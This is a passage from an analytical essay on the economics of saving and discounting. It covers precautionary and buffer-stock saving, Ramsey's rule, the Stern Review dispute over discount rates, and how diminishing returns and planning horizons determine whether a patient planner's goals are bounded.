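| Interest rate | If income is certain | If income stays uncertain enough |
|---|---|---|
| Above her time preference | Grows without bound | Grows without bound |
| Equal to her time preference | Generally settles at a finite level | Grows without bound |

If she cannot borrow, her wealth must grow without bound whenever her consumption does, because she can spend only what she has. Her income is "uncertain enough" if, at every date and whatever she has learned by then, the present value of her future income has at least some fixed chance of falling outside any sufficiently narrow range. Enough variation in the interest rate can have a similar effect, even when her income is certain.

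When the interest rate is above her time preference, waiting pays. A saved pound grows faster than she discounts it, so she keeps moving spending into later years. The case where the two rates are equal is more surprising. Write $V'(a_t)$ for the value to her of one more pound when her wealth is $a_t$. If she plans well, then

$$V'(a_t)\geq E\left[V'(a_{t+1})\right]$$

If a saver expected an extra pound to be worth more to her next year, she would save more now. The value of another pound to her therefore never rises on average, and it cannot fall below zero. A theorem in probability implies that such a quantity approaches a fixed value over time.

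The value to her of another pound must settle at zero. If it settled above zero, her spending would settle at a fixed level while her income kept varying unpredictably. Her wealth would eventually either fall below her borrowing limit, which is not allowed, or grow so large that she ought to be spending more. For someone who always gains a little from more money, the value approaches zero only as wealth grows without bound, whereas someone fully satisfied by £50,000 a year reaches zero with a finite fund.

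This strongly supports the view that patience can make a bounded goal open-ended, but only if more resources always serve the goal a little better. The consumer is like the broomstick that keeps adding water for a tiny gain. She has no competing use for her effort, since she gives up only earlier consumption by saving.

Chamberlain and Wilson say their proof does not explain the result very convincingly in economic terms, and they call it "a bit misleading" to attribute everything to caution about risk. In one of their examples, someone plans for a fixed number of years, and the value she gets from consumption follows a quadratic curve. Each year her income equals last year's multiplied by a random factor that averages 1. Her best plan is to spend her whole income every year, so on average her consumption never rises. This is true whether she plans for ten years or ten thousand, so a very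 long horizon does not always have the same result as an endless one. Their theorem also describes only what happens in the limit and gives no date by which anyone becomes rich.

### Impatience, insurance and other people's savings

If someone's rate of time preference is above the interest rate, she would rather spend some of her savings now when she has plenty. When she has little, she worries more about the next shock and saves. Economists call this pattern buffer-stock saving. Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, define her target as the amount of wealth at which caution exactly offsets impatience. She builds up her savings when they are below the target and runs them down when they are above it.

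When income is growing, she can have a target even if she has no pure time preference. Carroll and Shanker's condition for an individual target, with the symbols used earlier, is

$$E\left[\frac{\left((1+r)/(1+\delta)\right)^{1/\eta}}{\tilde G}\right]<1$$

The numerator is how fast she would like her spending to grow if there were no risk, and $\tilde G$ is how fast her long-run income actually grows, including random changes. With δ = 0, η = 2 and a 3 percent return, she would like her spending to grow by about 1.5 percent a year. If her income is equally likely to grow by 4 percent or not at all, the left side is 0.995, so she has a target. The target is a ratio of wealth to income, so her wealth still grows with her income but does not keep growing faster than it. Carroll and Shanker recommend that economists stop using "patience" without saying which kind they mean.

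Their paper also covers a case that resembles Keynes's purposive man. Suppose a woman has no pure time preference, faces no risk, earns 3 percent and has η = 1. She divides her wealth, in present value, equally among the years she plans for, so she spends a fiftieth of it in the first year if she plans for fifty years and a thousandth if she plans for a thousand. With an endless horizon, the share is zero and she puts off consumption forever. With η = 2, she would spend about 1.5 percent of her wealth each year even with an endless horizon, although her wealth would still grow by about 1.5 percent a year. Both cases assume that more consumption always adds to her well-being.

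Insurance weakens the motive to save by removing some of the risk. If a thousand people like the woman who earns £40,000 or £60,000 pool their earnings, and their luck is unrelated, each person's share varies by only about £300 around £50,000, so she needs a much smaller reserve. Perfect pooling would make income certain, and Chamberlain and Wilson's consumer would then generally settle at a finite level when the interest rate equalled her time preference. In practice, insurance has large gaps. Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes (1994), in *The Importance of Precautionary Motives for Explaining Individual and Aggregate Saving*, built a model of lifetime saving that included precaution. It matched total American wealth, and the differences in saving between education groups, better than either a standard life-cycle model or a buffer-stock model.

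Even without insurance, a society of cautious savers faces a limit that a single saver does not. *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving* (Aiyagari, 1994) models an economy of many households that face separate income risks and cannot borrow freely. If the interest rate equalled their rate of time preference, each household would try to accumulate without bound. But businesses can use only so much capital at a given rate of return, so as savings grow, the interest rate falls below the households' rate of time preference. At that lower rate, each household wants only a finite reserve.

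The extra saving may be fairly small. In the December 1993 working paper, Aiyagari found that precaution raised the share of national income saved by less than 3 percentage points under moderate and realistic assumptions. According to the summary of *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving* (1994), the increase could be as much as 7 to 14 points if earnings vary a lot and bad years tend to follow bad years.

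A patient minority of households might keep accumulating wealth at an interest rate low enough that everyone else had stopped, depending on how far the rate falls. *Leverage constraints and real interest rates* models households that save heavily to avoid reaching their maximum permitted debt. This saving can push the interest rate well below even the most patient household's rate of time preference.

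## How much a planner who does not discount would save

Even without risk, a society has a reason to save. Savings earn a return, so giving up some comfort now can leave its descendants better off. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much a society should save if it cares about every generation equally. His answer, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), was so high that some later economists treated it as a reason to discount the future.

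Ramsey imagined a community that lasts for ever, never changes in size or tastes, and never loses its savings to war, earthquakes or a selfish generation. It gives later enjoyments the same weight as earlier ones, because Ramsey thought that discounting them was "ethically indefensible" and came only from a weak imagination. A planner for this community has an endless horizon, no pure time preference and perfect foresight, so any restraint she shows must come from something other than a short horizon, impatience or uncertainty.

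### Bliss

Undiscounted utility over an endless future can add up to infinity under every plan, so the planner cannot choose the plan with the largest total. Ramsey avoided this problem by assuming that utility has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and adding up how far each year's utility falls short of it.

Suppose Bliss is 8. A plan that falls short by 5, 3 and 1 in its first three years before reaching Bliss has a total shortfall of 9. A gentler plan that falls short by 4, 4, 3 and 1 before reaching Bliss has a total shortfall of 12, so it is worse. A plan that stays at 7 forever has an infinite shortfall, so any plan that reaches Bliss in a finite time is better, however hard its early years are.

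Ramsey thought a community could reach such a limit either because more capital stopped adding to its income or leisure, or because its members already enjoyed life as much as they conceivably could. He also allowed that utility might approach the limit without ever reaching it. He dismissed the possibility that utility rises for ever without a limit, because he thought economic causes alone could give people only a finite rate of enjoyment. He said little to defend this claim, although a good deal depends on it.

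### Ramsey's rule

Keynes showed Ramsey a short way to find the best amount to save. Let $c$ be the community's yearly consumption, $S$ its yearly saving, $U(c)$ its yearly utility, $U'(c)$ the value of one more pound of consumption, and $B$ Bliss.

If the community spends an extra pound this year, it gains $U'(c)$. It also saves a pound less, so it needs an extra $1/S$ of a year to reach the position it would have been in. (If it saves £1,000 a year, the delay is about nine hours.) Everything after that, including Bliss, arrives late by the same amount. Over the whole future, the community therefore gets $1/S$ of a year more at its present utility and $1/S$ of a year less at Bliss, which costs it $(B-U(c))/S$. On the best plan the gain from spending the pound equals the cost, so

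$$S\,U'(c)=B-U(c)$$

In words, saving multiplied by marginal utility equals Bliss minus present utility.

If $U(c)=-1/c$, then η = 2. Utility rises towards zero as consumption grows, so Bliss is zero, although no finite income reaches it. An extra pound is worth $1/c^2$, and the rule becomes $S/c^2=1/c$. This gives $S=c$, so the community saves half its income.

At a return of 4 percent, consumption then grows by 2 percent a year. After about 35 years it reaches the level the community could have had from the start by saving nothing, and it stays above that level from then on.

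Ramsey also gave an illustration with invented numbers for a family:

| Yearly spending | £150 | £200 | £300 | £500 | £1,000 | £2,000 | £5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 (Bliss) |

In Ramsey's example, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300 and live on £200. At that level of spending, its utility is 5 units below Bliss, the maximum, and an extra pound is worth about a sixtieth of a unit. Ramsey's rule is that the amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound spent, should equal the shortfall from Bliss, and 300 times a sixtieth is 5. He remarked that this was "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest". But the family's want is bounded, because £5,000 a year satisfies it fully. The family lives very frugally until it reaches that income, and then has no reason to save.

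### Adding a discount rate

Ramsey's rule in this form covers only a planner who does not discount. A more general result follows from the Ramsey equation, $r=\delta+\eta g$, where $r$ is now the return on capital. On the best plan, consumption grows at $g=(r-\delta)/\eta$. If all income comes from capital and capital always earns $r$, a society that saves a fraction $s$ of its income makes its capital grow at $sr$. Capital and consumption should grow at the same rate, which gives

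$$s=\frac{r-\delta}{\eta r}$$

In *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the economist Partha Dasgupta explains why capital and consumption have to grow at the same rate. If capital grew more slowly than consumption, it would eventually run out. If it grew faster, people would consume less at every date than they could have, as though society had thrown away part of its capital at the start. So even a planner who does not discount has no reason to accumulate wealth that nobody will ever use.

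With a return of 4 percent, the formula gives these saving rates:

| Curvature | δ = 0 | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 100% (no best plan) | 75% | 25% |
| η = 2 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| η = 3 | 33% | 25% | 8% |

At every level of curvature, someone who discounts at 3 percent would save four times as much if they stopped discounting. This is good evidence that impatience can greatly reduce saving, as the argument's second premise requires.

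The saving rate in the column for δ = 0 is 1/η, whatever the return. A higher return makes each pound saved more productive, but it also makes later generations richer, so they need that pound less. With this kind of utility function, the two effects cancel exactly.

No society could follow the 100 percent saving rate in the first row, because saving everything leaves nothing to consume. At η = 1, utility is logarithmic and has no upper limit, so there is no Bliss to measure from. Economists can still compare two plans by keeping a running total of utility for each and checking which total eventually stays higher.

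Suppose one society saves 90 percent of its income and another saves 99 percent, both at a 4 percent return. The second starts with a tenth of the first's consumption and takes about 640 years to catch up. If welfare is measured as the logarithm of consumption, the second society's total welfare moves ahead after about 1,280 years and stays ahead. A society that saves 99.9 percent eventually overtakes both. Any plan that saves less than everything eventually loses to a thriftier one, but saving everything is the worst plan because nothing is ever consumed. An immortal who always waits another day to drink his wine has the same problem, because he never drinks it.

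### Whether the sacrifice is a reason to discount

The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed in the 1960s how extreme the demands on one generation could become. Kenneth Arrow restated the reasoning with an example in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995). A society lives on perishable goods, so it cannot save. Then only the first generation gets a chance to invest. For each unit of goods it gives up, every later generation receives a tiny extra amount. If the planner does not discount, an endless series of tiny gains outweighs any finite loss, so the first generation should give up almost everything it has.

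Arrow expected people to object that real investments are available to every generation. He therefore turned to the usual model with a constant return, and took 1.5 as a reasonable upper estimate of η. In that model, a society that does not discount should save at least two-thirds of its income. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation." He concluded that pure time preference must be positive, and very tentatively put it at about 1 percent a year. He repeated the conclusion in *Discounting, morality, and gaming* (1999).

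At a 4 percent return and η = 1.5, a discount rate of 1 percent lowers saving only from 67 to 50 percent of income, which most people would probably still find intolerable. Arrow would have needed a discount rate of about 3.1 percent to bring saving down to 15 percent through discounting alone.

He was also arguing about how people ought to weigh the future. He accepted that a planner who did not discount would demand these sacrifices, and he took that as a reason to discount. His argument therefore gives some support to the third premise, that patience removes the stopping point, if his model of the economy is good.

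Arrow then suggested that people may recognise a duty to treat all generations equally without feeling bound to sacrifice themselves completely to it. Each generation would favour itself over later ones but weigh all the later ones equally. A person who thinks this way might plan for ten thousand years and still keep most of her income, because concern for herself limits how much she saves. A longer horizon or better foresight would not necessarily change that.

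Koopmans also had a more abstract argument. Suppose we give every endless series of generations a single score that rises whenever one generation gains and none loses, and that changes only slightly when the series changes slightly. Koopmans, and later the economist Peter Diamond, showed that any such score must give less weight to later generations. Yet Arrow quotes Koopmans as having "an ethical preference for neutrality" between generations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Koopmans advised working out what a discount rate would require in practice before adopting it on principle.

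Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, answer the abstract argument by pointing out that humanity will probably not last forever. If the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, and each person's utility has an upper and a lower limit, everyone's expected utility adds up to a finite total. A planner who gives later generations less weight only because humanity may die out before they are born has no pure time preference.

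### The dispute over the Stern Review

Nicholas Stern had already used this kind of discounting in the Stern Review, his 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change. He set δ at 0.1 percent a year, which amounts to a nearly 10 percent risk of extinction each century, and η at 1. The report called for spending about 1 percent of world output a year on immediate action.

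Dasgupta objected in *Accounting for well-being* (2006) that the same two numbers lead to absurd advice about saving. With a 4 percent return, the formula gives a saving rate of (4 − 0.1)/4, or 97.5 percent of national output, which would leave the present generation to live on a fortieth of what it produced. Britain was saving about 15 percent at the time. Smith, in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, attributes a similar objection to the economist Martin Weitzman, but Weitzman's was that the implied rates do not describe how people actually save.

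Dasgupta largely accepted the low discount rate and attributed the high saving rate to the choice of η. He argued that a value of 1 implies that we should spend huge amounts on later generations even if they will be much better off than we are. He suggested considering higher values, which would lower the saving rate. British tax data and people's insurance choices suggest an η somewhere between 1.3 and 4, which would lower saving considerably, but the formula would need an η of 6.5 to bring it down to 15 percent.

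His encyclopedia entry applies the formula, with a 5 percent return, to the values that three climate economists had chosen:

| Economist | η | δ | Saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Cline | 1.5 | 0 | 67% |
| William Nordhaus | 1 | 3% | 40% |
| Nicholas Stern | 1 | 0.1% | 98% |

Dasgupta notes that China has saved 40 to 45 percent of its income in recent years. He thinks 67 percent is more than any country saves but not beyond belief. He calls 98 percent outlandish, particularly because under the formula even a very poor society should save that much. He adds that "capital" here has to include education, health, knowledge and natural resources, much of which national accounts leave out. Britain's 15 percent is therefore not quite comparable with the 67 and 98 percent rates, since a country that pays for schools is also building up capital in his broad sense.

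The main reply to Dasgupta is that the formula describes a very unusual economy. All income comes from capital, the thousandth factory adds as much as the first, and people get richer only by saving. Cai and Nitta report in *Treating the Future Equally* that Stern answered Arrow in a similar way, saying that Arrow's model left out some of the things that affect the best saving rate and that its solution was ad hoc. Chichilnisky and colleagues suggest that technical progress may be relevant. Ramsey had also noticed this, and thought that inventions were a reason to save less if they made income easier to earn, though they could also create new needs and so raise the level of Bliss.

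A slightly more realistic model shows how much difference this makes. Let capital receive a fixed share α of output, say one-third, with the rest going to labour. Returns now fall as capital accumulates, because 10 percent more capital raises output by only about 3 percent. Let technical progress make people richer at a yearly rate $g$ even if they never raise the share of income they save. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so yearly saving is $g$ times the capital stock. The capital stock is worth α/$r$ years of output, since it earns the share α at the return $r$, and the Ramsey equation sets $r$ at $\delta+\eta g$. The planner therefore saves

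$$s=\frac{\alpha g}{\delta+\eta g}$$

With Stern's values and 2 percent growth, this comes to about 32 percent of output instead of 97.5. With η = 2 it is about 16 percent. Published saving rates usually include the replacement of worn-out capital, and if 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the two figures become 33 and 26 percent. Even though this planner hardly discounts at all, some countries have saved at similar rates. Either rate would still be a large change for a country saving 15 percent.

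### Adding one generation at a time

So far the planner has looked ahead forever. In *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, Nakano and Nishimura (2026) solve the problem for any number of generations, which shows the effect of each extension of the horizon. They use logarithmic utility (η = 1), and capital in their model lasts only one generation. The final generation consumes everything left.

Without discounting, the first of $N$ generations should consume this share of its output:

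$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha+\alpha^2+\dots+\alpha^{N-1}}$$

If returns are constant, α is 1 and the share is simply $1/N$, as it was for the woman who divided her wealth equally among the years she planned for. The rest of the output goes to the next generation, both to replace worn-out capital and to add to it:

| Generations planned for | Passed on, constant returns | Passed on, α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
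| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 31% |
| 10 | 90% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 33% |

With falling returns, extending the horizon beyond the third generation barely changes how much a planner would save. If the first generation passes on 10 percent more, the second produces about 3 percent more, the third about 1 percent and the fourth about a third of a percent. A sacrifice made today can do very little for people ten generations away, so even a planner who cares about them as much as about herself has little reason to make it for their sake.

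Cai and Nitta study the falling-returns case and extend the horizon to infinity. A longer horizon means more capital and less consumption at any given date, but the saving rate settles at α and capital settles at a finite level, where one more unit would produce just enough to replace itself. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so the planner's goal is open-ended. She still accumulates only a finite stock, even though she is perfectly patient.

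A patient planner may not want the longest possible future. Nakano and Nishimura also let her choose the number of generations, and assume that a life adds value only if its consumption is above some minimum. If she has 150 units of capital that earn no return, and the minimum is 1 unit per generation, the best plan is about 55 generations that consume 2.7 units each. Planning for 100 generations would lower the total value, and planning for more than 150 would make it negative.

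### Where saving stops

In Ramsey's model without discounting, the planner keeps saving and consumption keeps rising until either the return on capital or the value of further consumption falls to zero. Her patience does not determine which happens first. If she discounted at 3 percent, she would stop adding to capital when the return had fallen to 3 percent.

The gap between those two stopping points can be modest. Suppose capital's share of output is one-third, 5 percent of capital wears out each year and technology does not improve. A society that does not discount ends up with about twice as much capital as one that discounts at 3 percent, and about 7 percent more consumption. If technology keeps improving, capital keeps growing in both societies, but only in step with output. If returns fell forever without reaching zero, capital in the society that does not discount would keep growing,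 but more and more slowly.

Saving can also end because people have what they want. Suppose spending £50,000 a year satisfies everyone fully, and the value of spending an extra pound falls in a straight line to zero at that point. Under Ramsey's rule, they save half the gap between what they spend and £50,000. On an income of £40,000 they spend £30,000 and save £10,000. On £45,000 they save £5,000, and on £50,000 they save nothing, even though they don't discount the future.

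The planner with $U=-1/c$ and a constant return never stops saving. When her consumption has risen from £50,000 to £1 million a year, she has closed 95 percent of the gap to Bliss but still saves half her income. Like the broomstick that keeps adding water, she keeps saving for a tiny gain, because the consumption she gives up is also worth almost nothing to her.

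## When diminishing returns limit a goal and when they do not

Diminishing marginal utility does not always make a patient planner stop saving. It depends on how marginal utility falls, and on whether it falls with the amount she has this year or with the total she will ever have.

### Three shapes of utility

Suppose the value of a year is the logarithm of what a person spends in it (η = 1). Each doubling of her spending then adds the same value, so going from £20,000 a year to £40,000 is worth as much as going from £2 million to £4 million. Utility has no ceiling, and whether she stops seeking more money depends on what the next doubling takes. If she earns an hourly wage, each doubling takes twice as many hours as the last, and she will soon prefer free time to more work. If she has investments that return 3 percent and leaves them alone, each doubling takes about 23 years of waiting,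 however large they are.

Utility can also approach a ceiling that it never reaches. With $u(c)=1-e^{-c}$, for example, one unit gives 63 percent of the maximum, five give 99.3 percent and ten give 99.995 percent. Another unit always helps, but after ten it adds almost nothing, so the goal is bounded.

Other wants can be fully satisfied. A child needs one course of a vaccine, and a second course adds nothing.

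Diminishing returns can lead someone to refuse a gamble however large the prize, but only if her utility has an upper limit. Suppose she can toss a fair coin for a prize of any size, but keeps only a tenth of her resources if she loses. With logarithmic utility, she accepts if winning would leave her with more than ten times her present resources. With $u(c)=1-e^{-c}$ and 2.3 units of resources, she already has 90 percent of the maximum utility. She refuses whatever the prize, because the average utility of winning and losing cannot exceed about 60 percent of the maximum. Someone who is already fully satisfied also refuses, because she has nothing to gain.

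### A limit on each year

Imagine a village with 100 tonnes of coal and no way to get more. The value of a winter is $1-e^{-c}$, where $c$ is the number of tonnes the villagers burn, so ten tonnes make their houses about as warm as anyone wants. They do not discount. Because each further tonne adds less within any one winter, they do best to spread the coal evenly. If they plan for $T$ winters, the total value is

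$$V(T)=T\left(1-e^{-100/T}\right)$$

and a little more coal adds value at a rate of $e^{-100/T}$ per tonne.

| Winters planned for | Coal per winter | Total value | Value of a further tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 tonnes | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 100 | 1 tonne | 63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 tonnes | 95 | 0.90 |

The villagers have all the warmth they want when they plan for ten winters, so another tonne of coal is nearly worthless. If they plan for a thousand, every winter is cold, and another tonne adds 0.90 to the total value, compared with an average of 0.95 for each tonne they already have. Doubling their coal would raise the total by 90 percent, which is close to linear. The same amount of coal would still satisfy them in any one winter, but they now have far more winters to heat.

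The exact shape of the utility function hardly matters at that point. If the value of a winter were $\ln(1+c)$, which has no ceiling, another tonne would be worth 0.09 with a horizon of ten winters and 0.91 with a horizon of a thousand. If value rose linearly up to one tonne and then stayed flat, another tonne would be worth nothing at ten winters and 1 at a thousand.

A longer planning horizon also changes the villagers' attitude to risk. The collector's bet is double or nothing, with a 51 percent chance of winning. The villagers would still refuse it if they planned for a thousand winters, but they would accept it if they planned for more than about 2,500. So, as the argument's third premise implies, patient people with a very long horizon can be willing to stake everything on slightly favourable odds, even if what they want is easy to satisfy each year.

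Economists know a milder version of this effect from household finance. *Time diversification, liquidity constraints, and decreasing aversion to risk on wealth* (Gollier, 2002) studies someone who can spread a single risk to her wealth over many years of spending. A loss of £50,000 is a disaster if it all comes out of one year's spending, but it costs only £1,000 a year over fifty years. If she cannot borrow, her horizon is effectively shorter, and she becomes more cautious.

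But the villagers' goal remains bounded at any finite horizon. With 10,000 tonnes they could stay warm for a thousand winters, and another tonne would again be worth 0.00005. The amount that counts as enough grows in proportion to the horizon, so the value of another tonne depends on how much they have for each year they plan for.

If the villagers plan for ever, no amount of coal is enough. They also have no best plan, because spreading the coal more thinly over more winters always raises total utility a little. Mitra and Sorger (2015), in *Noncooperative Resource Exploitation by Patient Players*, describe the same problem for any single user of a resource that does not grow, and show that competition can remove it. Suppose two equally patient villages share one store, and their utility has a constant curvature of η = 1/3. By Mitra and Sorger's formula, each village burns about 38 percent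 of the remaining coal every winter, because the other can burn whatever it saves.

Discounting also restrains the villagers. Even with an endless horizon, at a discount rate of 3 percent a year they would burn 2.4 tonnes in the first winter and slightly less in each later one, until the store ran out after about 82 years. Another tonne would be worth only 0.09 to them. For wants like these, much of the restraint does come from impatience.

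### A limit on all of history

Suppose a founder has £100 million and wants to see one cathedral finished, which will cost £80 million. Once the cathedral is complete, another £10 million does nothing for this goal, whether she plans for two centuries or two thousand. Her want has a single limit for all of history, unlike the villagers' wants, which have a limit for each winter.

A longer horizon can still change what the founder does, but only once. If the building takes 150 years and she counts only the next 50, she may give nothing. When her horizon reaches 150 years, the goal becomes worth £80 million to her, and a longer horizon doesn't increase that value.

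She might also want the cathedral to stay standing. Like the gardener's wish to keep her garden, this goal applies to every year, so she needs money for repairs in each year she plans for. Many real goals combine something to finish with something to maintain, and a longer horizon mainly increases the resources needed for maintenance.

### People in place of years

The numbers would be the same if the villagers' thousand winters were a thousand households in one winter. A charity with 100 tonnes of coal soon runs out of uses for it if it serves ten households, but not if it serves a thousand, even though each household is easy to satisfy. Thornley describes the Total View, on which the value of a population is the sum of each person's welfare. Someone who holds this view can infer little about the returns to helping more people from the diminishing returns within each life.

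Whether diminishing returns limit the charity's goal depends largely on whether the number of people is fixed. If the charity cares only about people who are alive now, a finite amount of coal would keep them all warm. If it also values creating new people who will live well, it can use more resources to create more of them.

The dynasty that Nakano and Nishimura studied is an example. If the planner had 300 units of capital instead of 150, she would choose about 110 generations instead of 55, and each would consume the same amount as before. Further consumption within each generation is worth less and less, but twice the capital is worth twice as much to her because she spends it on additional generations.

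One way to avoid this result is to limit the total value that similar lives or experiences can add, wherever and whenever they occur. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, develops such a theory. If welfare adds up, the best use of fixed resources is to make as many copies as possible of whichever lives yield the most welfare per unit of resources. MacAskill finds that hard to believe. On his theory, each near-copy of an experience adds less value than the one before, and the total value of any world has a limit. But in the version he proposes, returns stay roughly constant until the number of near-copies is large, so the limit on similar experiences would not restrain anyone for a long time.

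A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked what justifies a ceiling when a logarithm also gives diminishing returns. With a logarithm, enough barely happy lives could again outweigh a utopia, although the number needed might rise from n to something like 10ⁿ. As with the coin toss, a logarithm greatly raises the payoff needed to justify an extreme choice but does not rule the choice out.

### When other people supply most of the total

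An upper limit on total value across history may also fail to restrain someone who contributes only a small part of that total. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) discusses theories on which the value of the whole universe has an upper limit. If the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only very slightly, and over such a small range a smooth curve of diminishing returns is almost a straight line.

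For example, suppose the value of having $n$ cathedrals in the world is $n/(n+10{,}000)$, which can never exceed 1, and the world already has 10,000. Ten more would add almost exactly ten times as much value as one more. A builder who cares about the world's total would therefore get nearly constant returns from her own work, and what she had already built would not make her slow down. She still might not work hard, because each cathedral would add so little value that almost any other want could outweigh it.

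*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* gives a more general version of this argument. In certain circumstances, a wide range of theories on which value does not simply add up come to agree with theories on which it does, so the number of people matters linearly.

The builder would have a stopping point if she cared only about what she had added. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a limit on one's own contribution has major problems as a theory of what makes the world better. It can favour one option even when another gives the world at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. But it is much more plausible as a description of what people want. The founder wants her own cathedral, and the thousands that already exist neither satisfy nor weaken that desire.

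Someone who counts bad things separately from good ones may have a great deal to do even if the value of good things has a low ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a theory on which a good society in one solar system gets at least halfway to the ceiling, and an equal amount of bad counts at least as much. On this theory, a civilisation that filled 10²² star systems could lose more than half its possible value if one part in 10²² of its resources went to bad things. Its members could have far more good than they needed and still spend huge resources looking for the last few injustices.

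### Goals that are hard to classify

A goal's name often does not make clear whether its limit applies to each year separately or to all of history. It helps to ask whether a second year of success would add as much as the first.

A man who wants an heir to inherit his farm can be satisfied by one child. If he instead wants his family line never to die out, he has a new want in every generation, as the villagers do, but one surviving branch satisfies it completely each time. Each generation normally earns its own living, so he does not need a store that will last a thousand years. Extra branches are useful mainly as insurance, like the family's extra barns, so his horizon can be very long without making him acquire much.

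Preserving a species is similar. Forethought suggests that species, works of art and accomplishments seem to have special value from being realised at all, with copies adding less. If this were a species' only value, nothing would have been lost when the dodo went extinct, because it had already existed. But conservationists clearly want living animals in every future century. One healthy population may be enough at any given time, and the yearly cost of protecting it need not grow. Preserving as many species as possible is a much more expensive goal, though it has a limit unless the goal also includes new species appearing.

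Knowledge works differently, because a discovery can last without anyone repeating it. A mathematician who wants to know whether a certain conjecture is true needs only one proof. If she wants to know as much as possible, she can settle individual questions but may never run out of new ones. Suppose the first answer is worth 1 and each later answer is worth half as much as the one before. However many answers she finds, their total value stays below 2, and she soon has almost everything she wants. If instead the second answer is worth 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, the first thousand answers are worth about 7.5 in total and the first million about 14.4, and the total keeps growing without limit. Curiosity can therefore be open-ended, though when the gains are this slow, other wants could easily end the search. Patience matters here because it gives her time for more questions.

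Fame can mean at least three things. One is being the first to do something. Roald Amundsen led the first expedition to reach the South Pole, in 1911, and no later spending could improve on being first. Another is being remembered. A person may want this for every year after her death, but a good book or a statue may be enough for centuries at little cost. A third is being more famous than everyone else, and a person who wants this has what Keynes called a relative need. If her rivals keep trying to overtake her, she can never finish, and a longer horizon means facing more rivals.

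### Whether years simply add up

In the villagers' calculation, a thousand good winters are worth a thousand times as much as one. People may not value their own lives this way. Someone who has had sixty good years might want another less than she would have after only twenty.

Bommier and Rochet (2004), in *Risk Aversion and Planning Horizon*, use a formula that allows for this:

$$U=f\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}u(C_i)\right)$$

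Here $u(C_i)$ is the value of year $i$ on its own, and $f$ turns the sum of these yearly values into the value of the whole life. If $f$ is a straight line, the yearly values add up. If $f$ flattens out, good years partly substitute for each other, so returns diminish over the whole life as well as within each year.

One of the functions they use is $f(A)=(1-e^{-kA})/k$. With $k=0.1$, no life can be worth more than 10. At a thousand winters, a further tonne of coal is worth 0.00007 to the villagers instead of 0.90. The villagers burn the same small amount each winter, but a thousand slightly warm winters already add up to nearly all the value they can get.

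A longer horizon can also make such a person more careful. If the value of a year is the logarithm of consumption, extending Bommier and Rochet's two-period example shows that she risks a share of her wealth roughly proportional to $1/(1+kN)$, where $N$ is the number of years she plans for. With $k=0.1$, someone who plans for fifty years risks a third of the share that someone who plans for ten years does. If $k$ were zero, the horizon would make no difference.

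Some evidence suggests that people do not value a series of years by simply adding up the value of each one. In *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, Rohde and Yu (2022) tested whether people prefer good and bad outcomes to be grouped together or mixed over time. For example, one lottery might give you either two good years or two bad years, with equal odds, while another gives you one of each in a random order. Any given year has the same chance of being good in both lotteries, so someone who simply added up the value of the years would not care which she got. On average, participants were averse to outcomes that rose and fell together, as we would expect if good years partly substitute for each other. This does not show that the value of a whole life has a ceiling, because each good year can add less than the last while the total still grows without limit.

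Bommier and Rochet say that empirical studies have "consistently rejected" the assumption that people value a lifetime as the sum of its years. The evidence from investment is less clear. They cite a study that followed Americans over time and found that they put a larger share of their financial wealth into risky assets as they aged, which fits the theory that people take more risk when their horizons are shorter. But most studies that compared people of different ages at one time found no significant relation between age and risk-taking.

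The value of a later year may also depend on its place in a whole life. A scholar's thirtieth year of work may be her best because of the twenty-nine before it. In that case $f$ curves upwards, and a longer horizon gives her more reason to acquire resources than the villagers' calculation suggests. But someone else may feel that her life's work is complete and that more years of the same would add little. Forethought asks whether you would use an extremely long life to relive the best possible experience over and over, even if it never bored you, or would choose a wide variety of wonderful ones. Most people would probably choose variety. If so, repetition has diminishing returns over a whole life, but new experiences might still give people a reason to go on living and to acquire the resources they need to do so.

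### When the resource grows

The villagers' coal does not grow, and this makes a great difference. Suppose they own a wood instead. It holds as much fuel as 100 tonnes of coal, and whatever they leave uncut grows by 3 percent a year. They still do not discount, and each winter's value still simply adds to the others. On the best plan, a further tonne of fuel at the start is worth:

| Winters planned for | Coal | Wood |
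|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

With the wood, planning beyond the first century changes little. Even if the villagers plan for ever, a further tonne is worth only about 0.15, or 0.008 if the wood were twice as large. They can have enough for ever, just as a finite fund can pay a lasting income. But if the number of households also grew by 3 percent a year, the wood would never outgrow their needs, and a long horizon would again leave each household short.

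Economies may stop growing when they reach a limit, as a wood does when it fills its valley. *Characterizing the Sustainability Problem in an Exhaustible Resource Model* (2012) examines when a society that is using up a resource can build enough other capital to keep consumption above some fixed level forever. Whether it can depends on its technology. If it can, it may be able to satisfy modest wants for any number of years.

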